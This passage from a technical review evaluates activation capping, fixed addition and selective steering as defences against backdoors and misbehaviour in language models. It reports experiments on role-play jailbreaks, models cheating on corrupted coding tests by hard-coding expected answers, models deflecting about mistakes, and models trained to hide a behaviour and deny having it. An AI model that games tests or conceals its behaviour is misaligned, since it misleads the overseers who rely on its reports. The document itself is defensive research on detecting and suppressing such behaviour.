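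In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code but drifted away when users confided emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. Capping along this axis therefore uses the floor described earlier.

The researchers recorded the coordinates of 912,000 responses, some by the default assistant and some in character, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the floor. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. They applied the cap at every token, in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

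The paper seems to count percentiles down from the assistant end, so a floor at the 25th percentile would raise about three-quarters of the recorded responses, most of them presumably role-play. Under the usual convention, it would raise only the lowest quarter. The first reading fits better with the paper's statements that the default assistant's own average is at about the 25th percentile and that a cap at the 1st percentile is stricter than one at the 25th.

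On either reading, the floor is close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. If those responses are spread evenly around their average, the floor moves about half of them. This matches the earlier case of a cap set at the clean mean, where the mean squared change is half that of clean-mean replacement. If this experiment shows no damage, that is therefore better evidence that short movements within the normal range do little harm than that capping leaves most clean activations unchanged.

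The researchers tested safety with 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful responses 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced that rate by nearly 60 per cent in relative terms, which would leave about 26 to 35 per cent of the attacks working, a poor result for a backdoor defence.

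They measured capability on 541 instruction-following problems (IFEval), 1,400 general-knowledge questions (MMLU Pro), 1,000 mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 171 tests of emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). They report no overall loss at the chosen settings, and some settings slightly improved some scores. But they chose the settings using these same benchmarks, which biases the result towards showing no loss. They also summed the changes across benchmarks, so a gain on one can again hide a loss on another. Small losses would also be hard to detect, since in a related experiment changing only the software lowered scores by 2 to 3 per cent.

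The four benchmarks also omit the clean inputs that capping is most likely to affect, since none requires the model to stay in character. Harmless requests to write in a particular author's voice lower the coordinate. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A floor on the coordinate therefore changes harmless fiction as well as harmful role-play.

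The capability tests compared capped models with unedited ones, so they don't show whether adding a fixed vector along the same axis would have reduced capabilities more than capping.

### An English threshold applied to other languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found that the cap would alter a large set of ordinary inputs. They rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B for 31 languages, using 30 characters and 50 questions. They then compared the English threshold with the coordinate of the model's average default activation in each language on the English axis, averaging over the eight capped layers.

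English was the only language whose average default activation was above the threshold. In the other 30, the average was below it, so the cap would raise the activation even though the model was behaving normally. The gap was generally larger for languages with less text on the web.

The direction also varies by language. Its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Sampling noise explains little of this, because two independent estimates of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886. An English cap applied to Swahili text would therefore use a threshold from the wrong distribution, along a direction that only partly matches the Swahili persona axis.

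Yoo and colleagues did not run the capped model in these languages, so the effect of capping on its answers is unknown. It might improve safety, since the rate of harmful assistance on a role-play jailbreak in nine languages fell from 51.1 to 22.9 per cent when they added a vector pointing towards the assistant end. But a backdoor defender wants clean behaviour to stay the same, and a threshold based only on English prompts could change nearly every conversation in another language.

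### Cheating on impossible coding tests

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* compares capping and fixed addition along the same direction. Qwen3.5-27B worked on programming tasks whose tests the benchmark's designers had corrupted so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code. The researchers also gave it the original tasks, with valid tests, to see whether an edit reduced its programming ability.

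They estimated the direction from passages of the model's reasoning that a language model had labelled as cheating or as declining to cheat. For each group, they measured how its average activation differed from that of the rest of the same transcript. They rescaled both differences to length one and subtracted the declining one from the cheating one. They applied the edits at layer 35 to every reasoning token the model generated.

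The table shows the results for this direction. Each percentage comes from 60 attempts, two on each of 30 tasks. A cap of −4 lowers any coordinate above −4 to −4, while an addition of −4 lowers every coordinate by 4.

| Edit | Cheated on a corrupted task | Submitted honestly on a corrupted task | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
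| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Add −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Add −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Add −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Add −8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |

Both edits nearly eliminated cheating, and neither clearly harmed programming. With the settings pooled, the model solved about 75 per cent of the original tasks under capping and 72 per cent under addition, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 60 attempts, the 90 per cent confidence interval for a solve rate of 75 per cent runs from 65 to 83 per cent, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss from either edit.

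Capping has no clear advantage along other directions in the study. The researchers also directly trained two vectors, one for capping and one for addition, to make honest statements more likely and cheating statements less likely. Capping along the first at −8 gave a solve rate of 63 per cent, the lowest in the comparison. Adding the second at a strength of 16 eliminated cheating and gave a solve rate of 82 per cent, the joint highest.

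A floor did worse than addition at preventing cheating. The researchers estimated a direction that represents reasoning about a set of written rules against cheating, then set a floor on the coordinate along that direction. The strongest floor left cheating at 10 per cent, whereas adding the same direction at a strength of 8 reduced it to 3 per cent. Suppressing a backdoor is more like capping the cheating direction, since the aim is to remove a signal.

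### The footprint of a cap

The paper's case for capping rests mainly on how little it disturbs the model's activations. Its edits are small on average, change only some tokens, and keep the coordinate within a known range. The researchers averaged the scaled edit size described earlier over all tokens in five transcripts per setting, counting unchanged tokens as zero.

Lowering the threshold makes a cap both stronger and more intrusive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coordinates follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4:

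| Edit | Share of tokens moved | Average movement over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 8 | 2.3% | 0.03 |
| Cap at 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| Cap at −4 | 84% | 4.3 |
| Cap at −8 | 98% | 8.0 |
| Add −2 | 100% | 2.0 |

A high cap has little effect on the model, but a low one can move activations further than a modest addition does. Once the threshold is below nearly all coordinates, capping effectively replaces them with a poorly chosen constant. It is therefore hard to predict a cap's side effects without knowing its threshold.

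Even a high cap can affect a long task. The transcripts in this study ran to roughly 80,000 tokens each, so a cap that changed one token in a thousand would change about 80 per transcript. The effect depends on which tokens change. The researchers noticed that the coordinate became volatile shortly before the model cheated, and suspected that brief spikes were a better warning than a raised average. A cap suits this pattern because it removes the spikes and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone.

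If the direction encodes anything besides cheating, addition also applies that to every token. Steering away from cheating along this direction partly steers the model towards finishing its turn, because the passages in which it declined to cheat usually came just before it submitted its work. Some of the rise in honest submissions may therefore come from the model being more likely to submit anything at all. A cap along the same direction has the same problem, but it changes only tokens above the threshold.

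The settings did not carry over to a set of everyday language tasks, for which the researchers chose new settings on 91 examples and tested them on 309. They added −24 along the original cheating direction, compared with −2 to −8 in the coding experiment.

They also trained new vectors for these tasks. Without steering, the model cheated on 42 per cent of the prompts and gave degenerate answers to 4 per cent. The strongest cap reduced cheating to 18 per cent, with 8 per cent of answers degenerate. Addition at a strength of 24 reduced cheating further, to 12 per cent, with 6 per cent degenerate. Again, capping did not produce better answers, even though it should cause a smaller disturbance.

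### Moving only dishonest tokens

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared adding a fixed vector with two edits that act only on tokens on the wrong side of a boundary. They took 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake and a user asked about it. One system prompt told the model to answer truthfully and another told it to deflect. They trained a logistic regression classifier to separate the two sets of responses by their activations, and took both the direction and the boundary from it. The direction was close to the difference of means.

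Let p be a token's coordinate along the direction, where honest responses have higher values, and let b be the boundary. Let g be the distance between the honest and dishonest averages, and let α set the strength of each edit.

- Fixed addition changes every coordinate to p + αg.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection changes p only if it is below b, and then sets it to the honest average plus α standard deviations of the honest responses.
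- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection also acts only below b, and changes p to p + 2α(b − p). With α = 1, this reflects the token across the boundary to the same distance on the other side.

The target method clamps a token's coordinate to a chosen value. With α = 0, it becomes clean-mean replacement restricted to tokens on the wrong side of the boundary. The mirror method generally isn't clamping, because tokens that start with different coordinates end up with different coordinates. Capping is the special case α = ½, where every token below the boundary moves exactly onto it.

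The first worked example, in which clean inputs average 4 and triggered inputs average 14, makes the differences easier to see. We set the boundary halfway between them, at 9, and treat coordinates above it as unwanted. The table shows where each edit puts three tokens.

| Edit | Typical clean token, at 4 | Unusual clean token, at 9.5 | Typical triggered token, at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference subtraction | −6 | −0.5 | 4 |
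| Capping at 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Target method, α = 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mirror method, α = 1 | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |

All three selective edits leave the typical clean token unchanged. The target method moves the unusual clean token 5.5 units, and the mirror method moves it 1. Capping moves it least but leaves half of the trigger's shift in place. The mirror method is therefore attractive when some clean tokens fall just past the boundary.

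### Honesty gains and lost capability

Herbster and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.3-70B, editing one layer. On their own questions, a language model scored the honesty of Llama's answers from 0 to 100. Llama averaged about 93 when told to be honest and about 23 when told to deflect. All three edits raised its average honesty score when told to deflect to between 62 and 77. Scores for fluency and structure stayed between 87 and 89.

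The next table adds two outside tests. MASK measures whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. In AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between the edited and unedited models' answers to ordinary instructions, so a win rate of 50 per cent means the edit did no overall harm.

| Edit | Honesty on MASK | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 50% |
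| Fixed addition | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Target method | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Mirror method | 75.5% | about 42% |

The mirror method raised honesty almost as much as fixed addition and did far less damage to ordinary answers. The target method did about as much damage as fixed addition, although it was supposed to leave honest tokens alone. The classifier had learned to separate honest from dishonest answers about past mistakes, so text that was neither could fall on either side, and activations on ordinary instructions often lay near or below the honesty boundary. The target method therefore moved many of these tokens all the way to its target, while the mirror method barely moved those near the boundary.

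The target method did, however, preserve capability with honesty steering on Qwen3.6-27B and when the researchers steered a dismissive model towards compassion. The same formula can therefore preserve or reduce capability, depending on where neutral text lies along the steering direction.

Fixed addition did poorly in the AlpacaEval comparison at α = 4, the strength that best restored honesty. At that strength, it moved every token's activation by four times the distance between the honest and dishonest averages. An ordinary mean-difference subtraction moves activations by one such distance, so its squared movement is one-sixteenth as large. The experiment therefore does not show that a subtraction of the usual size would be equally harmful.

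The mirror method also used α = 4, which would be a poor choice for a backdoor defender. In the example above, it would move a typical triggered token from 14 to −26, far outside the clean range. With well-separated groups, α = 1 would be enough.

Fixed addition also did worse in long conversations, which single-answer tests would not have shown. It made the model repeat its own sentences and phrases more than the selective edits did, both over five turns of questions about a concealed mistake and over ten turns of emotional support. The mirror method caused the least repetition. In the emotional-support conversations, the text also became less coherent over the ten turns under fixed addition but not under the selective edits.

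Two further experiments resemble backdoors a little more closely because the fault was in the weights. In one, fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made the model broadly misaligned and lowered its MASK score from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Both the target and mirror methods used a direction from the model before fine-tuning. The target method raised the score to 79.4 per cent and the mirror method raised it to 74.6 per cent. Both scores are well above the original model's, and a backdoor defender would count the excess as an off-target effect.

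The other experiment used models trained to hide an unusual behaviour and deny having it. An automated investigator uncovered the behaviour in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of cases when given either selective edit as a tool, compared with about 40 per cent when given the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool. The edits made the models disclose a hidden behaviour, so the result doesn't show that they would suppress one.

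### Overlap between clean and unwanted activations

How much a selective edit degrades performance on clean inputs depends mainly on how many clean tokens lie beyond the threshold and how far the edit moves them. A threshold between the clean and unwanted groups leaves almost every clean token unchanged if the groups are far apart, but no threshold can fully separate groups that overlap.

Suppose that both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation and that the defender puts the cap halfway between their averages:

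| Distance between the averages | Clean tokens moved | Triggered tokens missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 standard deviations | fewer than 1 in a million | fewer than 1 in a million |
| 4 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 16% | 16% |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 42% | 42% |

Real backdoors may fall at both ends of this range. The insult trigger that Kim and colleagues plotted shifts the coordinate by about 39 standard deviations, which leaves plenty of room for a cap between clean and triggered values. The signal of their refusal backdoor was at least a hundred times weaker. If clean coordinates vary by a similar amount for that backdoor, the trigger shifts the average by less than half a standard deviation, and the signal lies inside the clean range.

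No cap works well in that situation. A cap set above the clean range leaves the backdoor unchanged, and one low enough to affect the backdoor also changes a large share of ordinary tokens. Clean-mean replacement would still remove the difference in the averages because it doesn't depend on identifying triggered tokens, but it would also erase whatever ordinary information the coordinate carries.

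Overlap can also arise because the backdoor uses a normal behaviour. In the earlier example, harmless requests have a coordinate of 3 and the model refuses harmful ones at 5. A trigger that moves harmless requests from 3 to 5 makes the model refuse them. A cap at 6 doesn't prevent this. A cap at 4 may stop the backdoor, but it also lowers the coordinate of real harmful requests and may stop the model from refusing those. A threshold on this coordinate can't distinguish triggered harmless requests from real harmful ones, because both have a value of 5.

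Combining evidence from several tokens may help when the overlap is only statistical. If a trigger shifts every token by 0.4 standard deviations and the tokens vary independently, the average over 100 tokens shifts by 4 of its own standard deviations. A defender could then decide once per prompt whether to edit. Neighbouring tokens are rarely independent, so the gain would be smaller in practice, and averaging doesn't help when the backdoor reproduces a normal state.

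### Choosing a threshold in practice

The reward-hacking study chose its thresholds using eight transcripts. Like the persona and honesty studies, it did not directly set the share of ordinary tokens that the edit would change.

For a backdoor, the most direct choice of cap is a high percentile of the coordinates on clean inputs alone. A cap at the 99.9th percentile changes one token in a thousand on similar text, whatever the shape of the distribution. The defender can then check attack success and lower the cap only as far as necessary. This method gives more control than setting the cap at a boundary between two classes, which can leave neutral text on the wrong side, as it did in the honesty experiment on Llama.

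The results in other languages and on non-coding tasks suggest that the clean sample used to compute the percentile should include every language and kind of task that the model will face. If the cap will act on single tokens, the sample should also consist of single tokens, because averages over a response vary less. Suppose that response averages and individual tokens are normally distributed around the same mean, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. A cap 2 units above the mean would affect about 2 per cent of response averages but 25 per cent of tokens. Capping several layers makes it more likely that a clean token will be changed, so the defender should count the clean tokens that change at one or more of those layers.

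Another option is to place the threshold where the output starts to deteriorate. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, did this while training models to describe their own hidden behaviours, such as switching to French when a rare tag appears. They estimated a direction for coherent English and penalised the model only when its activations fell below the level that separated coherent from incoherent text.

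Kutsyk and Zieliński apply their threshold to the cosine between the activation and the direction, not to the activation's coordinate along the direction, so it doesn't depend on the activation's length. That could be useful where lengths vary between tokens or languages. They wanted the models to report the hidden behaviour, not to lose it. For a defender, coherence is a loose standard, because an edited answer can read well and still differ from the original.
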